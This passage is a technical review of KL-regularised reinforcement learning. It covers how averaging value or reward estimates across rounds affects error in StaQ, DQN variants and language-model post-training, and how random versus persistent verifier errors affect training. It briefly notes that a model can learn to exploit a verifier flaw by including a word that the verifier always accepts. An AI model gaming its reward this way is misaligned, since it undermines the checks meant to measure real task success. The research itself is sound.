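Deleting old estimates does change the update. It is the same as a penalised update in which the latest estimate receives an extra term,

$$\frac{\beta^M}{1-\beta^M}\,(q_k-q_{k-M}).$$

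This term can make a new policy worse than the old one even if all estimates are exact. It vanishes as the values converge, because $q_k$ and $q_{k-M}$ become equal. Davey and colleagues prove (Theorem 5.1) that, for large enough $M$ and without evaluation errors, the policy still converges geometrically to the optimum of the entropy-regularized problem. With errors, their bound depends on a weighted average of errors, as it does for unlimited memory, but the average covers only the last $M$ rounds and the bound has additional terms that shrink exponentially as $M$ grows.

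At $\gamma=0.99$, "large enough" means $M$ must exceed $15.9/\ln(1/\beta)$. In the main experiments, the KL strength was 20 and the entropy strength fell during training to $0.4/\ln|\mathcal A|$. With three to six actions, $\beta$ therefore ends between 0.982 and 0.989, and the theorem requires roughly 880 to 1,430 stored networks, whereas Davey and colleagues normally used 300.

StaQ was tested on the five MinAtar games, which are simplified versions of Atari games, with 20 seeds per game and up to 5 million steps. A full run produces 1,000 value estimates, so $M=1{,}000$ amounts to unlimited memory, while $M=1$ leaves only the entropy bonus. Performance rose almost steadily with $M$. Runs with $M=1$ were sometimes unstable and could collapse, $M=100$ matched unlimited memory on most games, and $M=300$ or more was practically indistinguishable from it on all five.

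The averaging weights can explain this pattern. Under the final settings above, the estimates discarded with a memory of 100 would have had 16% to 33% of the weight in the full average. With a memory of 300, they would have had only 0.4% to 4%. The theorem's condition therefore appears much stricter than necessary on these games.

The same experiments test fairly directly how much fitting a policy network hurts performance. Davey and colleagues replaced the stored networks with a trained policy network and left the value estimation unchanged. Two versions that approximated the KL-penalised update scored between StaQ with $M=1$ and StaQ with $M=50$. A version with only the entropy bonus did worse than StaQ with $M=1$, which computes the same kind of policy exactly. In a smaller test with three seeds, training the policy network for more steps improved results on some games. This is consistent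 with fitting error as the cause, though the new policy network also has its own settings, which may also have affected the results.

Storing networks added little running time at this scale. On one game, a run took 9.6 hours with $M=1$ and 10.5 hours with $M=300$, compared with 13 to 14 hours for the versions with a trained policy network. Davey and colleagues expect memory and running time to become a problem on full Atari games, where the networks are larger.

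They also compared StaQ with standard algorithms, using 10 seeds:

| Task | StaQ, $M=300$ | M-DQN | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (MinAtar) | 49 | 32 | 21 | 9 |
| Breakout (MinAtar) | 44 | 41 | 29 | 10 |
| Freeway (MinAtar) | 62 | 59 | 55 | 59 |
| Seaquest (MinAtar) | 115 | 49 | 16 | 5 |
| Space Invaders (MinAtar) | 229 | 140 | 96 | 94 |
| MountainCar | −199 | −99 | −105 | −131 |

StaQ and M-DQN, which both average errors, beat DQN on all five games. The algorithms also differ in how they explore, estimate values and reuse data, so the table is weaker evidence about averaging than the comparison across values of $M$.

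StaQ failed on MountainCar because it did not explore enough. It starts from a nearly uniform policy, and a uniform policy never reached the goal in 5 million steps. StaQ therefore had no reward to learn from, and the entropy bonus kept its policy close to uniform. When Davey and colleagues made StaQ repeat each action for several steps, it matched the best of the other algorithms.

### Adapting the penalty to the error

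A constant $\lambda$ gives a round with a very large error the same weight as any other. Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, raise the penalty when the error is large:

$$\lambda_k=\max\big(c_1\|\epsilon_k\|,\;c_2\lambda_{k-1}\big),$$

with $c_2$ slightly below 1, so that the penalty falls only gradually afterwards. Each estimate enters the policy with weight $1/\lambda_k$. Their bound keeps the single factor of the horizon and replaces the plain average of the errors with a weighted one,

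$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\big\|\sum_j\epsilon_j/\lambda_j\big\|}{\sum_j1/\lambda_j},$$

plus terms for the start and for changes in the penalty.

Kitamura and colleagues tested the adaptive method on small random mazes, with an error between 0 and 100 only in every hundredth round. With $\lambda=50$, the standard method took about 1,000 rounds to come close to the optimum. With $\lambda=30$ it was faster, but its performance kept fluctuating. The adaptive method needed about 50 rounds and then stayed close to the optimum. This example suits the adaptive method unusually well because the errors are rare, large and known exactly. Kitamura and colleagues also tuned the method's constants for the best result.

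Weighting errors by their size can also create a bias. Suppose an error is +9 in 10% of rounds and −1 in the rest. A plain average converges to the mean, which is zero. If each round's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its error, the average converges to about −0.88. The effect should be weaker when there are many state-action pairs, because $\lambda_k$ then follows the largest error across all pairs and depends less on the error at any one pair.

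With neural networks, the true error is unknown. Kitamura and colleagues use the largest temporal-difference error in a batch in its place. A temporal-difference error is the gap between the network's estimate and its training target. Random transitions can make this gap large even when the estimate is right. A persistent error in the reward leaves no gap, because the training target contains the same error.

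The neural-network version uses the Munchausen form. It was tested on three control tasks with five seeds, and on two of them, Pendulum and CartPole, it learned more stably than M-DQN with a constant penalty. All versions ran without a target network, the slowly updated copy that normally stabilizes training. On those two tasks the adaptive penalty stayed below the constant value of 10, so a stronger penalty does not explain the result. But the method also shrinks the next state's estimated value whenever the penalty rises, which could stabilize training even without better averaging.

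### Averaging or another cause?

Better scores with a KL penalty are consistent with errors cancelling, but the penalty has other effects that could also raise scores. It keeps the policy random for longer, which can help a program find rewards. Vieillard and colleagues suggest this themselves, noting that the randomness fades as training proceeds. The penalty also slows changes in the policy, so older data stay relevant for longer and a wrong estimate can do less damage in each update.

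Some of the experiments limit how much of the results exploration can explain. M-DQN's policy is random in theory, but in the Atari tests it collected data as DQN does, by taking the action with the highest output except for occasional random moves. Extra randomness in the softmax therefore cannot explain its higher scores. StaQ uses the same temperature $\tau$ for every memory size $M$, so a larger memory does not make the policy more random once the values have settled. It does make the policy more random early in a run, because missing estimates count as zero.

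Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist also attribute their results to the log-policy term widening the gap between the outputs for good and bad actions, which makes network errors less likely to change the ranking. *Enforcing KL Regularization in General Tsallis Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Learning* (2022) likewise describes the term as equivalent, under certain conditions, to advantage learning, which is designed to widen this gap. In the published theorem, the gap grows by a factor of $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, or 19 at $\beta=0.9$, but the correct factor is $1/(1-\beta)$, or 10. A problem with a single state shows this, since each new gap is the difference in reward plus $\beta$ times the old gap.

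The wider gap and the averaging are largely the same effect. If the gap is ten times as wide, a new error of a given size matters by a factor of one tenth, the same as the latest estimate's weight in the moving average.

Slower policy change is harder to rule out, because a larger $M$ in StaQ, or a larger $\beta$ in the DQN variants, both averages more estimates and slows the policy down. The direct measurement on MountainCar and Pendulum is better evidence that network errors partly cancel, but it did not test whether the cancellation improves scores. Comparing against a policy that changes equally slowly but uses only the latest estimate would help separate the two effects, but neither the StaQ nor the DQN experiments did this. Such a policy could, for example, move a small fixed fraction of its probability each round to the action that currently looks best.

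## Which language model training methods contain the averaging?

A language model training method averages its reward estimates if each round penalises distance from the previous round's policy. The most common methods instead penalise distance from a fixed reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, so their target policy depends only on the latest reward estimate. Other methods update the reference model after every batch or occasionally. A theory from November 2026 gives a strong reason to update it, based on how fast training converges rather than on how errors cancel.

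### Moving and frozen references

When the whole response is one action, the value estimate in round $k$ is a reward estimate $\hat r_k(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. With the previous policy as reference, exact updates again put the sum of all estimates in the exponent, so the policy after $T$ rounds is

$$\pi_T(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\hat r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

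With a frozen reference, the optimum in round $k$ is $\pi_{\text{base}}\,e^{\hat r_k/\tau}$, rescaled, which contains only the latest estimate.

In this one-step setting, the benefit of the sum has a short proof. By the closed form for a single update, $\pi_T$ maximises the average estimated reward minus $\lambda/T$ times the KL divergence from the base model. On that objective it does at least as well as a policy that samples from the base model and keeps only the best responses. If the base model produces a best response with probability $p$, that policy has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from it. The expected reward of $\pi_T$ therefore falls short of the best by at most

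$$\frac{\lambda}{T}\ln\frac1p+2\max_y\Big|\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\epsilon_k(x,y)\Big|.$$

At $\lambda=1$ and $p=1\%$, the first term is 0.0046 after 1,000 rounds. The same argument for a frozen reference gives $\tau\ln(1/p)+2\max_y|\epsilon_k(x,y)|$, and neither term shrinks with more rounds.

The reference model is usually frozen. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) most often uses the KL divergence of the trained model from an original reference model. To estimate it, a program samples tokens from the model in training and compares their probabilities under both models.

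Versions of the same algorithm can use different references. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a relative of PPO that uses group means instead of a critic. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original GRPO penalises distance from a reference such as the model after supervised fine-tuning, while iterative variants can use the current policy.

### What small gradient steps keep

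In practice, training does not reach the optimum in each round. It takes a few gradient steps from the last parameters, which therefore contain a trace of every earlier batch. To see how far this trace resembles the sum, suppose each response has its own adjustable score $\theta(y)$ and the policy is the softmax of the scores. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use this case in one of their proofs. With learning rate $\alpha$ and a frozen reference, one exact gradient step is

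$$\theta_{k+1}(y)=\theta_k(y)+\alpha\,\pi_k(y)\big(g_k(y)-\bar g_k\big),\qquad g_k(y)=\hat r_k(y)-\tau\ln\frac{\pi_k(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)},$$

where $\bar g_k$ is the average of $g_k$ under the current policy. The exact update with a moving reference adds $\hat r_k(y)/\lambda$ to the score. Both rules add the newest estimate to an old score, but the gradient step multiplies it by the response's current probability. A response with a probability of 1% thus gains evidence fifty times more slowly than one at 50%. If early noise makes a good response rare, the later estimates that would correct the mistake count for less.

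The frozen penalty also makes old signals fade. Let $s_k(y)$ be the difference between a response's score and its score at the frozen-reference optimum. While the reward estimates stay constant, each step moves $s_k(y)$ a fraction $\alpha\tau\pi_k(y)$ of the way to the average of $s_k$ under the policy. At $\alpha=1$ and $\tau=0.04$, a deviation from that average halves in roughly 34 steps for a response with 50% probability and in about 1,700 steps for one with 1%. Small steps therefore produce a fading average whose weights differ between responses and change with the policy. Without a KL penalty, old signals do not fade, but each response's signals are still weighted by its probability.

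The resemblance is even looser in a neural network, where responses share parameters, so a step for one response changes the scores of others. PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio between new and old probabilities. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on unusually long training runs, uses a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.4. Once a token's probability has risen by 40% within a round, further evidence in its favour from the same batch has no effect, whereas the exact update would add all of it.

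Moving the reference does not by itself turn gradient steps into the exact update. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)$ is zero at $\pi=\pi_k$, so if a program resets the reference before every gradient step, the penalty has no effect. Otherwise, the penalty affects training only from the second step of each round. According to Huang and colleagues, programs commonly take one to four steps per round.

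### Methods that fit the update by least squares

Taking logarithms of the exact update gives one equation per response:

$$\lambda\ln\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y|x)}{\pi_k(y|x)}=\hat r_k(x,y)-c_k(x),$$

where $c_k(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt. Several methods fit this equation by least squares. They need no separate KL term, because the policy in the denominator acts as the reference.

*REBEL* (2024) removes the unknown $c_k(x)$ by subtracting the equations for two responses to the same prompt. The change in their log-odds should then equal the difference in their rewards divided by $\lambda$. Each round fits this relation by regression on newly collected data, so a perfect fit in every round would give exactly the sum of all reward estimates.

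Moonshot AI trained its language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 with a related loss. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mirror descent from the current policy, with the mean reward in place of $c_k(x)$. Because of this substitution, each round adds the estimate only approximately.

Sampling new data from the current policy does not by itself make the estimates accumulate. Online direct preference optimization (DPO) also compares pairs of responses from the current policy, but Huang and colleagues point out that it keeps the base model in the denominator of the probability ratio in its loss, so it has the same optimum as training with a frozen reference.

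KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) is for training in which responses arrive late. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) starts from agents whose episodes last minutes and include tool calls. Workers generate responses with the last checkpoint they received while the learner keeps updating the model. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities. KLPO's reference is the sampler, the policy that generated the response, with the probabilities recorded at that time. KLPO fits the same logarithmic equation, so it does not have to multiply rewards by large, unstable probability ratios. Zhang shows that REBEL's loss is a special case that uses pairs of responses.

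When the reference policy is stale, the sum omits some of the estimates. Suppose every batch comes from the policy of $d$ rounds earlier and the program fits each target exactly. Then $\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_{k-d}\,e^{\hat r_k/\lambda}$. With $d=1$, the policy after ten rounds contains only the estimates from rounds 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. In general, it contains one of every $d+1$ estimates. With data of mixed lags, the policy would also include the other estimates, at reduced weight.

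KLPO also has a token-by-token version, which adds the sampler's advantage for each possible next token. The log-odds therefore accumulate values of successive policies, as in policy iteration. Zhang notes that the resulting policy over whole responses generally differs from the one obtained by treating a response as a single action.

### Periodic resets

ProRL, a method for prolonged training, keeps a KL penalty but occasionally replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that standard training with verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the divergence from the fixed reference comes to dominate the objective.

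*Scaling Up RL* reports such resets for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. NVIDIA's researchers used a penalty strength of 0.0001. At that strength, a divergence of 0.125 per token over a response of 8,000 tokens cancels a reward of 0.1, so even this weak penalty can matter late in training. They reset the reference and cleared the optimizer state when validation scores dropped or stopped improving. After the first run became unstable, they reset the reference and continued with the same settings, and scores rose again. Later resets coincided with other changes, such as sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 16, so those gains cannot be attributed to the new reference alone.

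If training reached the optimum between resets, the policy would contain one reward estimate per reset, so a few resets would average only a few estimates, although each may come from a model trained for many steps. At a KL penalty strength of 0.0001, a reward difference of 1 shifts the optimal log-odds by 10,000. The optimum after a single stage would therefore be almost greedy, and later estimates would have little chance to correct an error. Real runs stop far short of that optimum, so what they accumulate depends mainly on the gradient steps.

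Huang and colleagues list further variants. DeepSeekMath resets its reference when it retrains the reward model, and DeepSeek-R1 resets its reference periodically. EMA Policy Gradient uses a moving average of past parameters as the reference. If a fraction $\kappa$ of the old reference remains after each round, and the policy is a softmax of adjustable scores, solving every round exactly gives each estimate a weight of $1/\tau$ in its own round and $(1-\kappa)/\tau$ in every later round. At $\kappa=0.9$, the latest estimate has ten times the weight of any earlier one.

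The table describes the policy each method aims for in a round, not what a few gradient steps reach.

| Method | Policy that the penalty refers to | Do estimates accumulate? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO with a frozen reference | Starting model | No |
| Online DPO | Starting model | No |
| DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero (GRPO- and PPO-style training without a KL penalty) | None | Only through gradient steps |
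| ProRL and *Scaling Up RL* | Copy from the latest reset | One per reset |
| EMA Policy Gradient | Moving average of past parameters | Yes, with extra weight on the latest |
| Kimi K1.5 and K2 | Policy that generated the batch | Yes, approximately |
| REBEL | Policy that generated the batch | Yes |
| KLPO | Checkpoint that generated the response | Yes, at a lower rate when data are stale |

A moving reference can help even when averaging is not the aim. *Target Policy Optimization* tests a version of GRPO with a penalty of 0.04 on distance from the policy that generated the batch. When rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task, removing the penalty made the error rate rise during training. The paper attributes the stability with the penalty to keeping the policy close to the data used to compute the advantages.

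### Coverage collapse with a frozen reference

Huang and colleagues ask which methods make good use of a capable base model. They measure this capability by coverage,

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses}\,|\,x)}\Big],$$

the average number of responses one must sample to see a best one. Lower is better. Without any training, one can draw about $C/\varepsilon$ responses, up to logarithmic factors, and keep the one with the highest reward. This finds a best response with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. Training should ideally also have a cost that grows only moderately with $C$.

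Gradient training with a frozen reference can fail this test. In their example, a single prompt has one best response with reward 1, a runner-up with reward $1-3\varepsilon$, and about $1/\varepsilon$ responses with reward 0. The base model gives the best response a probability of 1/6, so $C=6$. It gives the runner-up 1/3 and the zero-reward responses together the remaining 1/2.

The average reward at the start is about 0.5. In the first gradient step, the score of the best response rises by about $0.083\alpha$ and that of the runner-up by $0.167\alpha$, because the runner-up is twice as likely. As the runner-up becomes more likely, its steps get larger. The average reward also rises, because probability moves away from the zero-reward responses. By the time the runner-up dominates, the best response is rare and its reward is only $3\varepsilon$ above average, so the gradient almost vanishes.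 An exact KL-penalised update with a moving reference would have raised the log-odds of the best response over the runner-up by $3\varepsilon/\lambda$ in every round.

Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. They prove that it occurs for any strength of the frozen penalty and any learning rate up to 1/5, even with exact gradients. Before the policy can stay within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward, $C$ must rise to at least $e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}/7$, and training takes at least

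$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}$$

steps. At $\alpha=0.2$ this is about one step for $\varepsilon=0.01$, 681 for $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 57 billion for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The theorem therefore matters only when one needs to separate responses of very similar quality. The reward rises throughout the collapse, so a training curve would give no warning.

A stronger penalty does not solve the problem, because the policy can end within $\varepsilon$ of the highest reward in this example only if $\tau$ is at most about $2.2\varepsilon$. A penalty that weak noticeably pulls the policy back only after the best response has become extremely rare.

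In a simulation with larger differences, the top two rewards were 1 and 0.8 and the best response started at a probability of 1/16. Gradient training with a frozen reference first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. It took 2,911 steps with the reference reset every 100 steps and a penalty about 30 times as strong, and 520 steps with the reference reset every 10 steps. Both methods used exact gradients and the learning rate that worked best in preliminary runs.

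### Approximate policy mirror descent

Huang and colleagues analyse approximate policy mirror descent as a remedy. Each round sets the reference to the latest policy and then trains on the penalised problem in an inner loop. A strong penalty makes this inner problem easier by keeping the target close to the current policy. Because the reference is reset each round, the policy can still move as far as necessary over many rounds.

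They write the penalty strength as $1/\eta$, so $\eta=1/\lambda$. If the program solves every round exactly, the loss in expected reward after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\log C}{\eta T},$$

where $C$ is the base model's coverage. This is the first term of the one-step bound above, averaged over prompts. The probability of a best response never falls from one round to the next.

With inexact rounds, the rate stays almost the same, $\log(2C)/(\eta T)$, if the KL divergence of each new policy from its target is at most

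$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}.$$

Most of this tolerance follows from a short argument. Let $p_t$ be the probability of a best response to some prompt after $t$ rounds. An exact update never lowers $p_t$, and an update that misses its target by a divergence of $\kappa$ lowers $\sqrt{p_t}$ by at most $\sqrt\kappa$. After $T$ rounds, $\sqrt{p_T}$ is therefore at least $\sqrt{p_0}-T\sqrt\kappa$. Since $p_0$ is typically around $1/C$, this bound keeps the total drop small relative to $\sqrt{p_0}$ only if $\kappa$ is well below $1/(CT^2)$. The logarithm in the tolerance comes from the bound on the loss.

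The theorem allows very little divergence per round. For $C=100$, $\eta=1$ and a target loss of 0.01, it requires 530 rounds with a divergence of at most $7.6\times10^{-11}$ in each. It then guarantees that, on at least 81% of prompts, every policy in the run produces a best response at least half as often as the base model does.

A more general version of the theorem shows what larger misses cost. If $\kappa_t$ is the divergence in round $t$, averaged over prompts, the loss is at most

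$$\frac{\log C}{\eta T}+\frac1\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\kappa_t+\frac{2\sqrt e}{\eta}\sqrt{C\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\kappa_t}{t+1}}.$$

In the same example, a divergence of $10^{-6}$ per round gives a bound of 0.096, and $10^{-4}$ gives 0.92, which is nearly useless if the highest reward is 1. The factor $1/\eta$ in front of the error terms is $\lambda$, so a stronger previous-policy penalty again gives fitting errors more weight.

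Huang and colleagues also count gradient steps for specific algorithms, assuming that log-probabilities and rewards are linear in the same fixed features. A PPO variant with resets and no clipping needs on the order of $CB^3/\varepsilon^3$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the size of the rewards in this linear model. A REBEL variant needs the same order of steps. A Kimi-style method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ steps, because it must use a stronger penalty to control the bias from the mean reward.

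In the collapse example, $C$ and $B$ are constants, so resets replace an exponential number of steps with a polynomial one. The advantage appears only at very small losses. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the guarantee with resets is of order $10^9$ steps, far more than the 681 that the theorem requires for a frozen reference. At $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, it is of order $10^{15}$ steps, compared with at least $5\times10^{34}$ without resets. For losses of practical size, the simulation is therefore better evidence than the comparison of bounds.

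In this theory, clipping limits how much a few responses with large probability ratios can distort the objective estimated from a batch, which reduces the number of samples needed. The guarantee still relies on the KL penalty, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether clipping alone would preserve coverage.

### Why the theory does not rest on error averaging

The analysis assumes that every reward is correct and uses the same reward function in all rounds. The exponent therefore sums $T$ copies of the same number, and averaging them gives that number back. If the reward had a persistent error, the theorem would still hold, but for the wrong reward.

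The analysis includes only the errors from finite batches and unfinished inner loops, measured as the divergence between the fitted policy and its target. The proof adds up these divergences, which are never negative, so even fresh sampling noise does not cancel across rounds in the proof. The required sample counts are therefore high. For the PPO variant, each batch must hold on the order of $d/\kappa$ responses, where $d$ is the number of features. At the tolerance in the example, this is more than $10^{10}$ responses per feature.

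The case for moving the reference would therefore be just as strong with a perfect verifier. The accumulated penalty also explains the recovery after the first reset in *Scaling Up RL* more simply than averaging does, because a reset removes the penalty at once, while averaging would need many rounds with different errors.

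## Does reward model or verifier error average out?

Averaging reduces the error of a reward model or verifier only to the extent that the error changes from round to round. A frozen reward model gives the same response the same wrong score every time, so averaging those scores doesn't reduce the error. In experiments from 2026, language models mostly kept learning when a verifier made random mistakes, but they could stall or collapse when it kept making the same mistake. None of these experiments varied a previous-policy penalty, and large batches alone could explain the tolerance to random mistakes.

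### Frozen and fresh reward error

A frozen reward model or a fixed set of unit tests is a fixed function of the prompt and the response, so it makes only persistent errors. A judge (a language model that grades responses) makes both persistent and random errors if it samples its verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 30% of the time and the right answer 90% of the time. Over many rounds, the variation between verdicts averages out and the average rewards approach 0.3 and 0.9, while the true rewards are 0 and 1. The remaining errors are persistent, but they don't change which answer ranks first. If the judge accepted the wrong answer 95% of the time, averaging would make the wrong ranking more certain.

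New human labels also bring errors that are partly independent of earlier ones. Random disagreement between labellers averages out, but a preference that most labellers share, such as one for longer answers, recurs in every new batch.

An error that repeats every round accumulates under a previous-policy KL penalty but not under a fixed-reference one. Suppose a reward model scores a wrong response 0.05 higher than the right one in every round, and the starting policy gives both the same probability. With a previous-policy penalty of $\lambda=0.5$, each exact update adds $0.05/0.5=0.1$ to the log-odds of the wrong response. After 100 rounds the log-odds reach 10, a probability of 99.995%. With a fixed-reference penalty of $\tau=0.05$, they stop at $0.05/0.05=1$, a probability of 73%.

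Suppose instead that the right response scores 0.05 higher on average, and the difference has fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table compares the two cases after 100 rounds. The last row combines the penalties, with $\lambda=0.45$ and $\tau=0.05$, so the averaging weight is 0.9.

| Penalty | Persistent error: probability of the wrong response | Fresh error: chance that the wrong response is the likelier one |
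|---|---|---|
| Previous policy only | 99.995% | 0.6% |
| Fixed reference only | 73% | 40% |
| Both | 73% | 14% |

A KL penalty toward the previous policy averages reward model or verifier errors that change between iterations. If an error persists, a KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy limits its effect, but this penalty limits the effect of a correct preference just as much.

The example assumes that both responses get a new score in every round, but a language model almost never generates the same long response twice. Because responses share the network's parameters, whether an error recurs depends on what different responses have in common. If a frozen verifier's mistakes followed no pattern the network could learn, they would act much like random noise. But if the verifier accepts every answer containing a certain word, the network can learn to exploit that mistake by including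 the word.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish random from systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic otherwise.

### Random verifier errors

Suppose a verifier accepts correct responses at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false-positive rate (FPR), with a new random draw each time. The average reward of a correct response then exceeds that of a wrong one by

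$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Averaging therefore ranks responses correctly if $J$ is positive and in reverse if $J$ is negative. With exact updates and a KL penalty toward the previous policy, the log-odds of a correct response would grow by an average of $J/\lambda$ per round.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same threshold for an idealised form of GRPO without a KL penalty. In their model, the probability of wrong responses falls to 0 if $J>0$, stays the same if $J=0$, and rises to 1 if $J<0$. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test results of individual responses. They ran each setting five times.

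Training with a perfect verifier raised the share of validation problems solved at the first attempt from 12.8% to 20.8%. The share reached 18.6% at $J=0.7$ and 13.4% at $J=0$. At $J=-0.1$, where the verifier is slightly worse than chance, it fell to 0.16%.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with $J>0$ changes the speed of learning but not its outcome. Their runs lasted only two passes through the data and ended with lower accuracy at every noise level than without noise, so they are better evidence for the direction of learning than for its outcome. In their formulas, the slowdown also grows as wrong responses become rarer. Once wrong responses are rare, their probability falls like $1/t^2$ with a perfect verifier but only like $1/t$ if the verifier rejects some correct responses. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, reducing the probability of a wrong response to 1% takes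 about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 21 times as many.

At $J=0.3$, false negatives alone gave 16.0% and false positives alone 14.6%. Early training explains this gap better than the late-training rates that Rad and colleagues connect it to, since those rates would put false positives alone ahead. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when most responses are wrong and the verifier accepts none of them. Under their formula, learning at the starting accuracy is about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

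These results don't require averaging through a previous-policy penalty, and Rad and colleagues set the KL strength to zero. Their batches hold 16 prompts with eight responses each. If half of the 128 responses are correct and $J=0.3$, the correct ones average 0.3 more reward than the wrong ones, and this difference has a standard deviation of at most 0.09. A single step therefore gives a mostly right signal about a feature that correct responses share across prompts. Training also used each problem only twice, so repeating problems can't have averaged away much noise.

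Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a different kind of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they inverted all test results for its whole group of responses with some probability, making a new random draw each time. The average reward on 90 validation problems stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without noise at tested noise rates up to 20%. It was two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially from 40% on. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of more than one point is possible.

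Flipping every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If each group is flipped with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $1-2p$ times its noise-free value, or 60% of it at $p=0.2$. Flipping the results of single responses hurt performance more. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.864 with single-response flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 without noise.

A likely reason is that flipping individual rewards makes equally correct responses look different. In a group of eight correct responses, inverting every reward leaves them all equal, so all advantages stay at zero. If only one reward flips, GRPO assigns that response an advantage of about −2.6. At a flip rate of 10%, at least one reward flips in 57% of such groups.

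### Random errors with a fixed reference

With a fixed-reference penalty, random errors can lower the final accuracy as well as slow learning. Even with unlimited samples, fresh random flips in the verifier's verdicts shrink the average reward difference between correct and wrong responses from 1 to $J$. The penalised optimum then multiplies the base model's odds of a correct response by $e^{J/\tau}$ instead of $e^{1/\tau}$. If the base model is correct half the time and $\tau=0.5$, the optimum is correct 88% of the time with a perfect verifier and 65% with $J=0.3$. Longer training does not raise these limits. A previous-policy penalty of the same strength would reach 99.8% after ten exact rounds at $J=0.3$, because the smaller reward difference accumulates over the rounds.

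In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for GRPO, that random reward flips always lower the accuracy at which training settles. They also trained small models on grade-school math problems with random flips. Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% accuracy without noise, 69.4% with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, and 48.4% with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives.

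The fixed reference may account for little of this loss. At $\tau=0.04$, the formula above still allows a probability of 99.9% at $J=0.3$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies on verifier errors, points to two other features of these runs: a fixed number of passes through the data and no clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six points.

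El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a correction that uses estimated error rates. In the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, so it cannot correct the score of any particular response. The scaling has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty.

They applied this correction to real, frozen reward models. One, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones on a test set, so $J$ is about 0.59 and the correction multiplies advantages by 1.7. Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 59.2%. The gain must come from the larger effective steps or the weaker penalty, because the correction did not remove the reward model's persistent errors.

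### Wrong labels that recur

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies wrong reference answers. A question with a wrong reference answer keeps that same answer in every pass through the data.

Zhu and Kang began by checking an earlier robustness claim. Shao and colleagues had trained a model on supposedly all-wrong labels and reported accuracy within 5% of clean training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the training labels were correct, either because the question had several valid answers or because the software had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. They removed the correct labels using language models and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

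Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained for three passes on these wrong labels, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean data. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Across benchmarks, the gap grew from about 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. With 50% wrong labels, none of five modified algorithms, including one that corrected for the true noise rate, consistently improved on GRPO.

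The wrong labels were the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model already tended to give these answers. Its average training reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones. Such errors are especially harmful because they reward responses that are already likely.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses with natural labelling errors. They corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

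They also object to a second robustness claim, by Lv and colleagues, who randomly flipped the rewards of up to 40% of questions with little loss. Zhu and Kang argue that random flips are a poor model of practical verifiers' errors because those verifiers usually apply fixed rules. Gupta and Joshi agree that most of the apparent contradictions in this literature come from comparing different kinds of error. One exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed in the same experiments at 30% random flips. At that rate, $J$ is 0.4, so the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts only slower learning.

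### Errors the model can learn to trigger

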